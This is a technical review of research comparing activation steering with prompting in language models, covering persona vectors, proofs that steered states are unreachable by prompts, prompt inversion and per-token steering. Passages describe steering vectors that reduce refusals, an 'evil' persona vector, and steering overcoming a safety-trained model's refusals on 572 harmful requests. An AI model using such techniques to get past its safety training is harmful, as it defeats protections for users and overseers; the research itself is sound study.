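A vector can still be partly a bias toward "Yes". In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets, most of them from the same collection of questions, and measured the effect on each item separately. Although they had balanced the answers when they built the vectors, steering tended to work better when the persona's answer was "Yes", and on several datasets almost half the items moved the wrong way. An average can hide this. If a vector raises the log-odds of the persona's answer by 3 on the "Yes" items and lowers them by 1 on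 an equal number of "No" items, the average is a rise of 1.

Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than individual responses, so it may not predict the response to any one question well. Different vectors can also have similar average effects. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, but the vectors often pointed in different directions.

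### Whether the hidden states match

In the questionnaires, examples and steering can substitute for each other in their effect on one measure, the log-odds of the persona's answer. This doesn't establish that 16 examples and a suitable vector leave the model in the same internal state, or even that any text would produce the steered state.

One result from the same experiments suggests that the states differ. If examples moved the hidden states along the steering direction, a vector built with examples already in the prompt should point the same way as the original. When Bigelow and colleagues built such vectors for psychopathy, the cosine similarity with the original dropped suddenly after a single example. The new vectors also steered less well when scaled to the original length. The researchers call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. In a different task, *Few-Shot Demonstrations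 Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding examples moved hidden states almost at right angles to the subspace representing the task's content.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested the match more directly. They gave a Llama model ten examples of English-to-Spanish translation, and then the same examples with the Spanish words shuffled. The difference between the last token's hidden states in the two prompts is the effect of the correct pairing at that token. They then steered the model on the shuffled prompt with a function vector, made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples. They ran a similar test on a Qwen model, using the task of putting verbs into the past tense.

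The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the natural difference in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. Shih and colleagues compared their effect with that of a strong intervention, which replaced the last token's state with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The vectors achieved 82% of that effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but less than 2% when scaled down to the natural length. Copying the state from the correct prompt at the chosen layer alone also did almost nothing. This may be partly because later layers still draw on the shuffled examples, but the steered state was clearly not a copy of the state that correct examples produce at that layer. The test covered one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, and the vectors were of a different kind from those in the persona experiments.

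The evidence is better for a weaker kind of match, in which text and steering both change a quantity that researchers can read from the hidden states. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rated them for happiness, sadness and four other emotions after each sentence. A linear function of the hidden state predicted these ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the model had read the story but not the question. Steering toward an emotion also shifted the ratings, but it affected related emotions too. For example, steering toward sadness raised the ratings for anger.

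Unlike difference-of-means vectors, the directions that predicted the ratings did not steer the model when added at a single layer, because later layers corrected the change. When added at seven layers at once, they could shift the target emotion further than difference-of-means vectors could, but they also affected other emotions more. The derivation of the persona formula assumes that the direction used to read a concept also steers it at a single layer, which was not true here.

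### Beyond two answers

A single log-odds value also describes concepts with more than two values poorly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that the average hidden states for the days of the week form a loop in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the loop, through states unlike those the model normally has. The most likely answer then jumps between non-adjacent days, and sometimes unrelated words become more likely than any day. Steering around the loop instead makes the answer pass through the days in order.

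Free-form writing is an even harder case. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a few examples often gave most of the benefit for broad targets, while more examples could make the results worse for very specific ones. Strong steering made the text less fluent and the model worse at following instructions, neither of which can show up in a questionnaire that records only "Yes" or "No".

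A vector's effect can also depend on the prompt in a way that simple addition doesn't capture. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tested a vector for the task preferences a model has in its default assistant role. When the model had to choose between two tasks, the vector worked under all six persona prompts, moving the average probability of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to 0.95. In open-ended answers, the same vector could strengthen whichever persona the prompt set up, and it appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

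## Searching for a prompt that reproduces a steered state

Even when steering and prompting change a model's behaviour in the same way, there may be no prompt that puts the model in the steered state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that under idealised assumptions there is almost certainly no such prompt. ("Non-surjective" here means that some hidden states can't be reached by any prompt.) Their proof concerns exact equality, so even a difference too small to affect the model's output counts as a mismatch.

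### Why two prompts never share a hidden state

The proof builds on a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They showed that two different prompts almost never give the last token the same hidden state. Write r(s; θ) for that state when the prompt is s and the weights are θ, and for two prompts s and s′ define

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

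The prompts produce the same state exactly when h(θ) = 0. A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations, which makes h real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a one-variable polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a random real number will almost surely not be one of them.

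Nikolaou and colleagues therefore need to find only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states. If the last tokens differ, they switch off the layers, so that each state is just an embedding, and choose different embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head to copy information from the token that differs. So random starting weights almost surely separate the prompts. Training preserves this, because a step of gradient descent almost never shrinks a region of possible weights to zero volume. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, so the result holds for all of them at once.

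Nikolaou and colleagues also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts directly in each of several models and found no pair that shared an internal state.

### Adding a steering vector

Suppose the steering vector v is drawn at random from a continuous distribution. At the steered layer, the hidden state r becomes r + v, which equals another prompt's state r′ only if v = r′ − r. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens, but the number of prompts is still finite, and so is the number of differences between their states. The probability that v equals any of these differences is therefore zero.

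A difference-of-means vector is not random, because it comes from the model's own hidden states. Mishra and colleagues treat it as a function of the weights, v(θ), and define

g(θ) = |r′(θ) − r(θ) − v(θ)|²

This function is also real-analytic, so they again need only one setting of the weights where it is not zero. In one of their constructions, the hidden state depends only on the token's position. A match would then require every positive prompt to have one length and every negative prompt another. They rule this out by assuming that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token throughout either set. Chat models break the second assumption as written, since their template puts the same tokens around every prompt. But the proof seems to need only a weaker assumption, that no position has one token in all the positive prompts and a different one in all the negative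 prompts.

The theorem also requires at least two prompts on each side. A vector made from a single pair, h(x⁺) − h(x⁻), is an exception, because adding it to the last token's state on x⁻ gives exactly the state on x⁺. But Mishra and colleagues prove that if a vector produces a match at one token, adding the same vector at the next token almost surely won't produce another. A researcher could maintain the match by choosing a new vector for every token, but that would amount to copying the other prompt's states.

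These proofs assume that hidden states are real numbers of unlimited precision, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has about 10^19,728 possible values. There are more than 10^20,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a last-token state. However, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no such pairs in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits, and only a small number after rounding to 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover rounding, although their experiments gave similar results on a model quantised to 4 bits.

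The result also depends on prompts being made of discrete tokens. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that common transformer blocks can produce any output if their input can be any list of numbers. The gaps between prompt-reachable states therefore come from the limited choice of tokens, not from limits on what the layers can produce.

### Recovering the prompt token by token

Mishra and colleagues tested the small instruction-tuned models Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. One of their steering vectors was for an "evil" persona, and they added it at the middle layer for every token. When they asked how to get ahead quickly in a career, the unsteered Llama model suggested setting clear goals and building a network, and the steered one recommended sabotaging anyone who got in the way.

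They then tried to work backwards from hidden states to a prompt using SipIt, a method from Nikolaou and colleagues. The first token's hidden state depends only on that token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed state. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. In the original tests on GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts exactly. It took 28 seconds on average for a prompt of 20 tokens, compared with over an hour when the researchers tried the tokens in random order.

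SipIt recovered the prompts from natural states in all three of the newer models, but on steered states it failed at the first token every time. The test is narrow because the first token's state can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so a match there was never likely. SipIt also looks only for prompts of the same length as the original, whereas people would normally set up a persona by adding an instruction, which makes the prompt longer.

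When Mishra and colleagues accepted the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they usually recovered the original question word for word, and the model answered it normally. This happened even at high steering strengths. They suggest that steering shifts the states in a way that no other prompt can reproduce.

There is a simpler explanation. Let d be the difference between the state that some other token would produce and the state that the original token produces. The steered state is nearer to the other token's state only if

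v·d > |d|² / 2

The nearest token changes only if the part of v that lies along d is more than half as long as d. If v is at right angles to all such differences, the original token stays the nearest however strong the steering is. A persona vector could easily be nearly at right angles to them, since it is meant to capture a manner of speaking rather than a particular word. The experiment therefore shows that swapping single tokens does not imitate the vector, but it doesn't test whether a longer prompt would.

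### Adding examples to the prompt

In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues allowed longer prompts and used a vector that makes a model refuse less often. They put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before each request and measured, token by token, how far the resulting hidden states were from the steered ones. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples also made the model refuse less. In the other models, the distance grew only slightly. The researchers conclude that examples and steering reach a similar result by different means.

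That may be right, but the distance between states is weak evidence for it. Without examples, the distance at the steered layer is simply |v|. If the examples shift the state by p, the distance becomes |p − v|, where

|p − v|² = |v|² + |p|² − 2(p·v)

The distance shrinks only if p·v is more than half of |p|². Suppose that v has length 5 and that the examples shift the state by exactly v, plus another 6 units at right angles to it because they also bring in new topics and wording. The distance then rises from 5 to 6, even though the examples have reproduced the whole steering vector. Measuring only the part of p along v would avoid this problem, as would a comparison with 64 unrelated examples. The translation experiment by Shih, Winnicki and Darve used shuffled examples as a similar control, which makes it better evidence of a real difference.

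### How close is close enough?

The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that "Answer in German" and "Please answer in German" never produce the same hidden state. Exact equality therefore separates two paraphrases just as surely as it separates steering from prompting. Prompts can reach each paraphrase's state but not the steered state. This difference means little, because adding a billionth to one entry of a hidden state would almost surely make it unreachable too. Mishra and colleagues could not require exact equality even in their own search. They ran candidate tokens in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic, so they counted a match when one token's state was about ten times closer to the target than the next best.

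Small differences like these seldom affect what a model does. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that the hidden states after a trained model's first layer fall into large regions within which small changes barely alter the output. Crossing a boundary between regions can change the output sharply. It would be useful to know how close a steered state comes to one that a prompt can produce, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

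Paraphrases offer a fair yardstick. Suppose that several wordings of a persona instruction all work, and that their hidden states on the same question are about 4 units apart. A steered state 5 units from the nearest of them would be almost as good a match as another paraphrase, whereas one 40 units away would be something else. Existing work suggests some conditions for such a test:

- The states should come from the same layer. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that paraphrases have much more similar states in the middle layers than in the early ones, while random pairs of sentences have a similarity of about zero at every layer.
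- Shared words are not enough. In *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), paraphrased questions had closer hidden states than unrelated questions, even though the unrelated ones had more wording in common.
- Only wordings that produce the behaviour should count. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that the paraphrases on which Llama 2 13B did worst also tended to be further from the original question.

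Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, made a similar comparison for whole collections of states. They measured how far several common interventions, including one based on differences of means, moved states away from natural ones, and how much the natural states differed among themselves. All the interventions they tested produced differences larger than this natural variation.

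They do not treat a departure from natural states as a fault in itself. It is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead if it activates a pathway that natural states never use, because the model may then show the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. That would not undermine a claim that a vector makes a model speak like a villain, but it may undermine a claim that the steered model works like one prompted to play a villain. A good test would therefore combine the paraphrase distance with patching, to check whether the remaining difference has any effect.

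### Text that approximates a steered state

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for text that brings a model's hidden states as close as possible to steered ones. The main steering vector made the model answer English questions in German. For each question, a program repeatedly changed tokens in a short added text to reduce the distance from the steered states. It measured this distance in four layers, at the few template tokens between the question and the answer.

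The distance fell, mostly in the first 100 steps, but never reached zero. The text still reproduced the behaviour. With a separate text for each of 30 questions, the share of German answers was 87% for Gemma 2 2B, 97% for two Qwen 3 models and 100% for Llama 3.2 3B. Adding the vector itself at the same template tokens gave 90% for Gemma.

The correspondence also worked in reverse, from text to steering vector. Akar recorded how each piece of text shifted Gemma's hidden states, averaged the shifts over the 30 questions and used the result as a steering vector. The vector produced German answers 67% of the time at its natural length and 80% at twice that length. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) goes further by training steering to imitate the effects of prompts.

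Distance only partly predicts behaviour. When Akar searched for a single piece of text that would work on many questions, the resulting text made Gemma answer 73% of new questions in German. In another version, GPT-5.5 rewrote the text into readable language halfway through the search, and the rate rose to 97%, although the final distance was about the same. For a vector that reduces refusals, the distances were similar to those for German, but the text reproduced the behaviour much less reliably.

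The match is also limited to a few tokens. Mishra and colleagues steered every token, including those of the question, which is harder to imitate. When Akar put the text before the question and tried to match the states of the question's tokens as well, the share of German answers fell from 60% to 33% at the usual strength. Requiring real words also lowered the success rate. At half that strength, added text succeeded 53% of the time in Gemma, whereas freely chosen lists of numbers in place of token embeddings succeeded 97% of the time. Converting those lists to the nearest real tokens produced no German answers.

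German is an easy case because a plain instruction would be enough to produce it. Comparing the optimised text with several such instructions would show whether its state is closer to the steered state than those produced by ordinary wording, and whether the remaining gap is larger than the gap between paraphrases.

### The objection to the Bayesian account

Mishra and colleagues use their theorem to argue against the Bayesian account by Bigelow and colleagues. If steering produces states that no prompt can produce, then no series of examples in a prompt can reproduce a steered model's internal state. They accept the account as a useful abstraction, but deny that prompting and steering are equivalent inside the model.

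A defender of the account can reply that the persona formula predicts log-odds, not hidden states. In the formula, one set of 16 examples is also equivalent to another, although by the injectivity theorem the two sets never produce the same state. If unequal states refuted the account for steering, they would also refute it for prompting without steering. Bigelow and colleagues exclude very strong steering, which they say pushes the states outside the region where the model's belief is defined.

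This reply works for behaviour. But Bigelow and colleagues also say that belief updating explains how steering affects representations, and they depict both methods as turning the model's state toward the same concept vector. That stronger claim could be false even if the formula predicts every answer correctly. The theorem does not test it, because two states can differ and still have moved equally far along the concept vector. They also found that the steering vector changed direction once the prompt contained an example, which is a worse sign for the claim.

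### Internal access and weakness to prompts

Mishra and colleagues warn against inferring, as researchers sometimes do, that if steering easily gets a model past its safety training, users could do the same with text. In one experiment, they tested seven models on 572 harmful requests, using both steering and one simple text-based attack. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training resisted the text-based attack every time, but steering overcame its refusals in 91% of cases.

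For the other six models, both methods worked on most requests, so the inference would have been correct. These success rates are probably too high, because the test only checked answers for common refusal phrases. In Akar's experiments, a similar check gave about twice the success rate of a stricter classifier.

The hardened model supports the warning better than the theorem does. To get a harmful answer, a user only needs a prompt that produces it, whether or not that prompt also reproduces the steered state. A model could therefore be vulnerable to prompts even if every steered state were far from any state a prompt can produce. Steering can show that a model is still capable of a behaviour, but measuring how easily users could bring it out requires tests with prompts.

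## What a prompt does to hidden states and how closely steering can imitate it

Steering almost never produces exactly the same state as a prompt, but a near match may be enough for most purposes. A single steering vector can copy the effect of an instruction that moves every hidden state by about the same amount in the same direction, but if the movement depends on the text or the token, the vector can copy only the average.

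### Mapping one instruction's states onto another's

Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave models the same inputs under two instructions, A and B, and looked for a single rule that turns the state under A into the state under B for every input. They recorded the state of the last token before the answer, at every layer, and tried five increasingly flexible types of rule. Here x is the state under A, and a and b are fixed vectors.

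| Rule | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | Moves every state by the same amount |
| Rotation with scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Turns or reflects the whole set of states and resizes it evenly |
| Per-axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | Stretches each coordinate by its own factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Stretches any direction and mixes directions together |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Bends the set of states |

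In these formulas, c is a number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix, M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network. The best shift is a difference-of-means steering vector made from the two instructions.

Three of the models took only text as input (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B), and three also took images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B). The text datasets were 1,920 short stories that varied in emotion and topic, 1,440 passages that varied in style and topic, and 1,247 short texts containing numbers. The image datasets were 1,600 pictures that evoke different emotions, 1,920 pictures of four scenes in seven styles, and the 1,000 photographs used for the questions about people. For the stories, instruction A might be about the topic and instruction B about the emotion.

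Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each rule on four-fifths of the inputs and tested it on the rest. They scored it by how much of the squared change in the states it explained. For a shift, ignoring differences between the fitting and test inputs, this share is

|p̄|² / (average of |pᵢ|²)

where pᵢ is the change for input i and p̄ is the average change. The share is 1 if the new instruction moves every state identically, and 0 if the movements cancel out.

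The shift explained the largest share of the change. Moving to an affine rule added the next most, followed by rotation with scaling, while per-axis scaling and the neural network added little. The shift dominated most in the early layers, where changing the instruction altered the states by no more than about 1% of their squared size. In the last layers this figure was 10% to 100%, and the more flexible rules mattered more. Results also differed between models. For example, a shift explained less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of Llama 3 or Qwen3.

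### What a shift leaves out

A rule can explain most of the change in the hidden state and still get wrong what the instruction asks for. Suppose one number in the hidden state tracks how many people are in a photograph. For photographs of one, three and five people, it is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 when the question is "Are there people?" and 1, 3 and 5 when the question is "How many people?" The average change is 2.7, so the best fixed shift adds 2.7 to each value, giving 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. This explains 77% of the squared change, but all three values now indicate about three people. Multiplying the original values by ten would reproduce the change exactly.

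A shift leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, and rotation with even scaling leaves their proportions unchanged, so neither can group photographs by the number of people if they were not already grouped that way. In the experiments, per-axis scaling brought the arrangement somewhat closer to the one the new instruction calls for. An affine rule was the first to nearly recover the arrangement instruction B produces, and the neural network came slightly closer.

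Cheng and Kriegeskorte then ran the model under instruction A, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the mapped state, and let the model write up to 50 tokens. A program checked the reply for keywords to judge whether it addressed question B and whether it was correct. The shift alone changed behaviour substantially, but the more flexible rules worked clearly better. They conclude that the smaller, more complicated part of the change has an outsized effect on behaviour.

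An affine rule can have many parameters. For Llama 3, M has about 16.8 million entries, and the largest text dataset provided only 1,536 inputs for fitting them. The rule worked on new inputs from the same dataset, so it had not just memorised the old ones, and it generally still worked when instruction B was reworded. But it transferred only partly to other datasets. The neural network was also a weak test of nonlinear rules, because its middle layer had only 512 units, too few to reproduce every affine rule, let alone more complicated ones.

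### How far an instruction moves each token

Because Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked only at the last token of the prompt, their results can't show whether one vector would suit every token of a reply. Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs studied this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They had a model write a reply under a prompt with an added instruction, then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. For token i of the reply, they write

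hᵢ(with instruction) = hᵢ(without instruction) + Δᵢ

This is true by definition, since Δᵢ is the difference between the two states. It describes a prompt as steering that can use a different vector for every token.

If every Δᵢ lies along the same direction z, then Δᵢ = cᵢz for some number cᵢ. If every Δᵢ also has the same length and the cᵢ all have the same sign, then Δᵢ = αz for every token, which is ordinary steering with a constant vector.

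Heyman and Vandeputte still approximate a prompt's effect on hidden states with a single direction, but they reject the assumption that the effect is equally large at every token. They instructed Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, that is, to flatter users and agree with them. In one example, a user complained that traditional holidays had become too commercial, and the model wholeheartedly agreed. The instruction strongly affected some tokens of such replies and had almost no effect on others. The effect was strongest at punctuation between sentences and at points where the reply could have become more or less flattering.

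They report the same unevenness for other traits and models. Their evidence is mostly individual replies rather than a measurement over a large collection, but the finding is to be expected because tokens differ in how much they attend to the instruction.

### Learning a strength for each token

To imitate this pattern, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength of steering depend on the hidden state. A state h becomes

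h + αλ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Training determines the direction z, the vector w and the number b, while α sets the overall strength. A token's state doesn't change if w·h + b is −0.4, but moves by 2.1αz if it is 2.1. This is close to a rank-1 LoRA update.

Their main training method adjusts these values until the steered states resemble the prompted ones at the steered layer and all later layers. It uses only replies in which the model followed the instruction. Another version steers at every layer, with a separate z, w and b for each.

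They tested the method on three personality traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up) and on AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025. AxBench covers 500 concepts that a model has to work into its replies. A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how relevant it is to the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1.

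The persona scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over the three traits. Heyman and Vandeputte set the strength of each steering method so that the steered model's replies were as coherent as the prompted model's. All the steering methods in the table except the difference of means were trained to imitate prompted states.

| Method | Persona: Llama 3.2 3B | Persona: Llama 3.1 8B | Persona: Qwen 2.5 7B | AxBench: Gemma 2 2B | AxBench: Gemma 2 9B |
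|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Per-token strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Per-token strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

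The difference-of-means vector did far worse than a prompt on every model. Training the vector to imitate the prompt helped a lot, even with the same strength at every token. Varying the strength by token clearly improved results further for personas when steering at one layer, but mattered much less when steering at all layers. This may be because later layers can make a constant vector's effect vary between tokens. When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant vector at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, its effect at layer 26 had begun to vary between tokens much as a prompt's does.

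### Instructions about format

The method was less successful on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the instruction. The steering results come from training only to make the prompted reply more likely, because this usually worked better on IFEval than training to imitate the prompted states.

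| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Per-token strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Per-token strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

Prompting did best on Phi-3 and was far ahead on Gemma 2 9B, while the best per-token method was slightly ahead on the other two models. A constant vector at one layer had almost no effect on three of the four models. The researchers fixed its overall strength at 1, so it might have done better with more tuning.

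Part of the gap comes from instructions that require a specific detail, such as how many sections to write. A prompt can include the exact number, but the steering method learns one intervention for the whole category. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out these instructions, per-token steering at all layers scored higher than prompting on three models. Prompting still scored higher on Gemma 2 9B, at 85.4% compared with 78.1% for steering.

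On Phi-3, steering at all layers reached 69.0% when trained to reproduce the reply, but only 48.8% when trained to reproduce the hidden states. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the mismatch between steered and prompted states. One direction per layer was apparently enough to produce much of the behaviour, but not the states that a prompt produces along with it. According to the lay summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method covers single instructions and can't yet replace a full system prompt.

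### Does steering beat prompting on AxBench?

Per-token steering at all layers scored higher than prompting on AxBench. On Gemma 2 2B, the steered replies expressed the concept more than the prompted ones did (an average rating of 1.06 versus 0.72), but they were less relevant to the question (1.43 versus 1.76).

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, and the results favour prompting. They compared 23 methods, including per-token steering at one layer and at all layers, on AxBench-style concepts, again with the two Gemma models. They also measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness, which AxBench leaves out. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more side effects overall. On Gemma 2 9B, per-token steering at all layers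 raised the concept rating by 1.30 points but worsened the other measures by a normalised average of 0.12.

Prompting therefore still gave the better balance between the intended effect and side effects in this test. Stronger steering generally increased both, and it could push a concept further than prompting did. When Yang and colleagues asked the questions in other languages, the intended effect often survived, but the replies tended to become less relevant and fluent.

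AxBench is also an unusual sample of what people ask models to do. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* points out that its concepts come from sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into many separate features. The concepts are often very specific, and the benchmark does not organise them by subject or breadth. A method that is good at inserting a narrow topic into a reply may not be as good at changing a model's general manner.

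### Are steered states as close as a paraphrase?

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the hidden states directly. If the prompt moves the state of token i by Δᵢ and steering moves it by sᵢ, the relative error is

|Δᵢ − sᵢ| / |Δᵢ|

The error is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for no steering. For comparison, the same error was also calculated for other instructions that ask for the same trait in different words.

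By this measure, steering can reproduce a prompt's hidden states more closely than a paraphrase of the prompt does. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, per-token steering at all layers had a lower error from layer 10 onwards than paraphrased instructions did.

Some of this advantage comes from averaging. The method learned from five wordings of the instruction, but none of them is in the input during steering, so it can do little better than imitate their average. Suppose the states under the five wordings lie in unrelated directions from a common centre, each at distance s. Any two of them are then about 1.4s apart, but each is only s from the centre. A steered state that matched the centre perfectly would therefore be closer to each prompted state than the state under any other wording is. Even so, the result shows that steered states can fall within the range of ordinary variation between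 prompts.

A constant vector added at one layer did much worse. At that layer, its relative error was above 1, so by this measure the steered states were further from the prompted states than the unsteered states were. The error dropped below 1 in later layers.

The high error may come mainly from tokens that the prompt hardly affects. Suppose a prompt moves one token's state by 6 and another's by 0.5, and a steering vector moves both by 3 in the same direction. The errors relative to the prompt's effect are 0.5 and 5, which average 2.75. Yet steering brings the states closer to the prompted ones overall, reducing the total squared error from 36.25 to 15.25, even though it moves the second token much too far.

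Different steering vectors can produce similar hidden states. When applied at all layers, the constant and per-token methods both produced states close to the prompted ones, but the vectors they learned for a given layer had low cosine similarity because training had distributed the changes differently across the layers. A vector that helps imitate a prompt therefore doesn't necessarily show what the prompt does at that layer.

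### Making one token do the work of two

The unevenness between tokens has a mathematical counterpart in attention. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out the conditions under which changing an existing token's state affects an attention head in the same way as adding a token to the prompt.

To see how this works, take the token that is doing the reading. The head computes a list of numbers called a query, q, from its state. From each token it can draw on, the head computes a key, k, and a value, v. That token's weight is

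exp(q·k / √d)

where d is the length of the key. The head's output is the average of the values, using these weights.

Now suppose that the last token of a question has a weight of 2 and a value of 0, treating values as single numbers, and that a prompt adds a token with a weight of 1 and a value of 3. Together the two tokens add 3 to the total weight and 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 to the weighted sum of values. Steering can produce the same head output without the prompt token by giving the last question token a weight of 3 and a value of 1, which also adds 3 to each.

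Zhu and Zhu prove that a single displacement of the hidden state can always achieve this for one head in one layer, with all the other states held fixed. The proof assumes that some change to the token's state can alter its weight without altering its value. This assumption is probably easy to satisfy. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a value has 128 entries and a hidden state has 4,096, so the state can change in at least 3,968 independent directions without altering the value. At least one of these has to affect the weight.

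The right displacement depends on which token is attending. Suppose a later token's query gives the question token a weight of 2, as before, but gives the prompt token a weight of 4. A match now requires a weight of 6 and a value of (2 × 0 + 4 × 3) / 6 = 2. The old displacement set the value to 1, so it doesn't produce a match for this token.

The same displacement keeps working if the new query differs from the old one only in directions that do not affect the match. Zhu and Zhu show that at most two directions affect it, so a query with 128 entries can change freely in at least 126 dimensions. But one of the directions that matter determines how much attention the prompt token gets relative to the question token, and this is likely to vary as a reply goes on.

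When a query is outside this matching set, the error is at most a constant times the query's distance from the set. Zhu and Zhu checked this in OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes normalisation and positional information that their proof leaves out. The error was very small for queries in the matching set and grew with distance from it. Longer prompts were generally harder to match. Steering more tokens with the same vector tended to make the errors larger.

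A real layer also has many heads, and the same displacement has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads that steering can match separately but not together. Matching both would require a number u for which u / (1 + eᵘ) is about 0.42, but this expression never exceeds 0.28. The later steps of the layer can sometimes cancel such mismatches, but this is not guaranteed. The theorem therefore shows only that steering can imitate a prompt token in one place in a model.

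### Steering only the start of a reply

A prompt influences a whole reply from the start of the context, so Zhu and Zhu asked whether steering could do the same. They added a difference-of-means vector only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four. They compared this with steering every token of the reply, using two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, being positive, being polite, giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and giving it in plain text.

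Steering just one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering every token, with less harm to the model's accuracy on test questions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a similar advantage on AxBench for vectors trained to act only on prompt tokens.

Prompts worked well for positivity, politeness and boxed answers, while steering worked better for refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, which a prompt for plain text has to overcome. But they used only one short prompt for each task, such as "Respond politely and respectfully," so better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

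Steering fewer tokens can require a stronger push. Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for the strength β that one token needs to replace steering of strength λ at several tokens:

β = λ × (total attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the one token)

If 128 tokens get equal attention and each has a steering strength of 0.1, a single token would need a strength of 12.8 to match them. In OLMo 3 7B, the strength predicted by this rule gave the closest match in attention output of all the strengths tested. It may not have been the best for controlling behaviour, because imitating full steering exactly could also reproduce the damage it does to the model's other abilities.

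The effect of such a brief intervention could last in two ways. Later tokens can draw on the steered token's altered state, much as they would draw on an added prompt token. Steering could also change the first words of the response, which then influence the rest. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and then refuse a request for help making a drug. Once "Sorry" is in the text, the unsteered model might well refuse too, just as adding "To" was enough to improve some answers in mathematics.

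The experiments do not separate these explanations. To test them, one could remove the steering after the first word but keep the word. This would be particularly useful on the formatting tasks, where steering affected how the model wrote its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. The opening word alone seems less likely to explain that, although it could still influence the answer through the reasoning in between.

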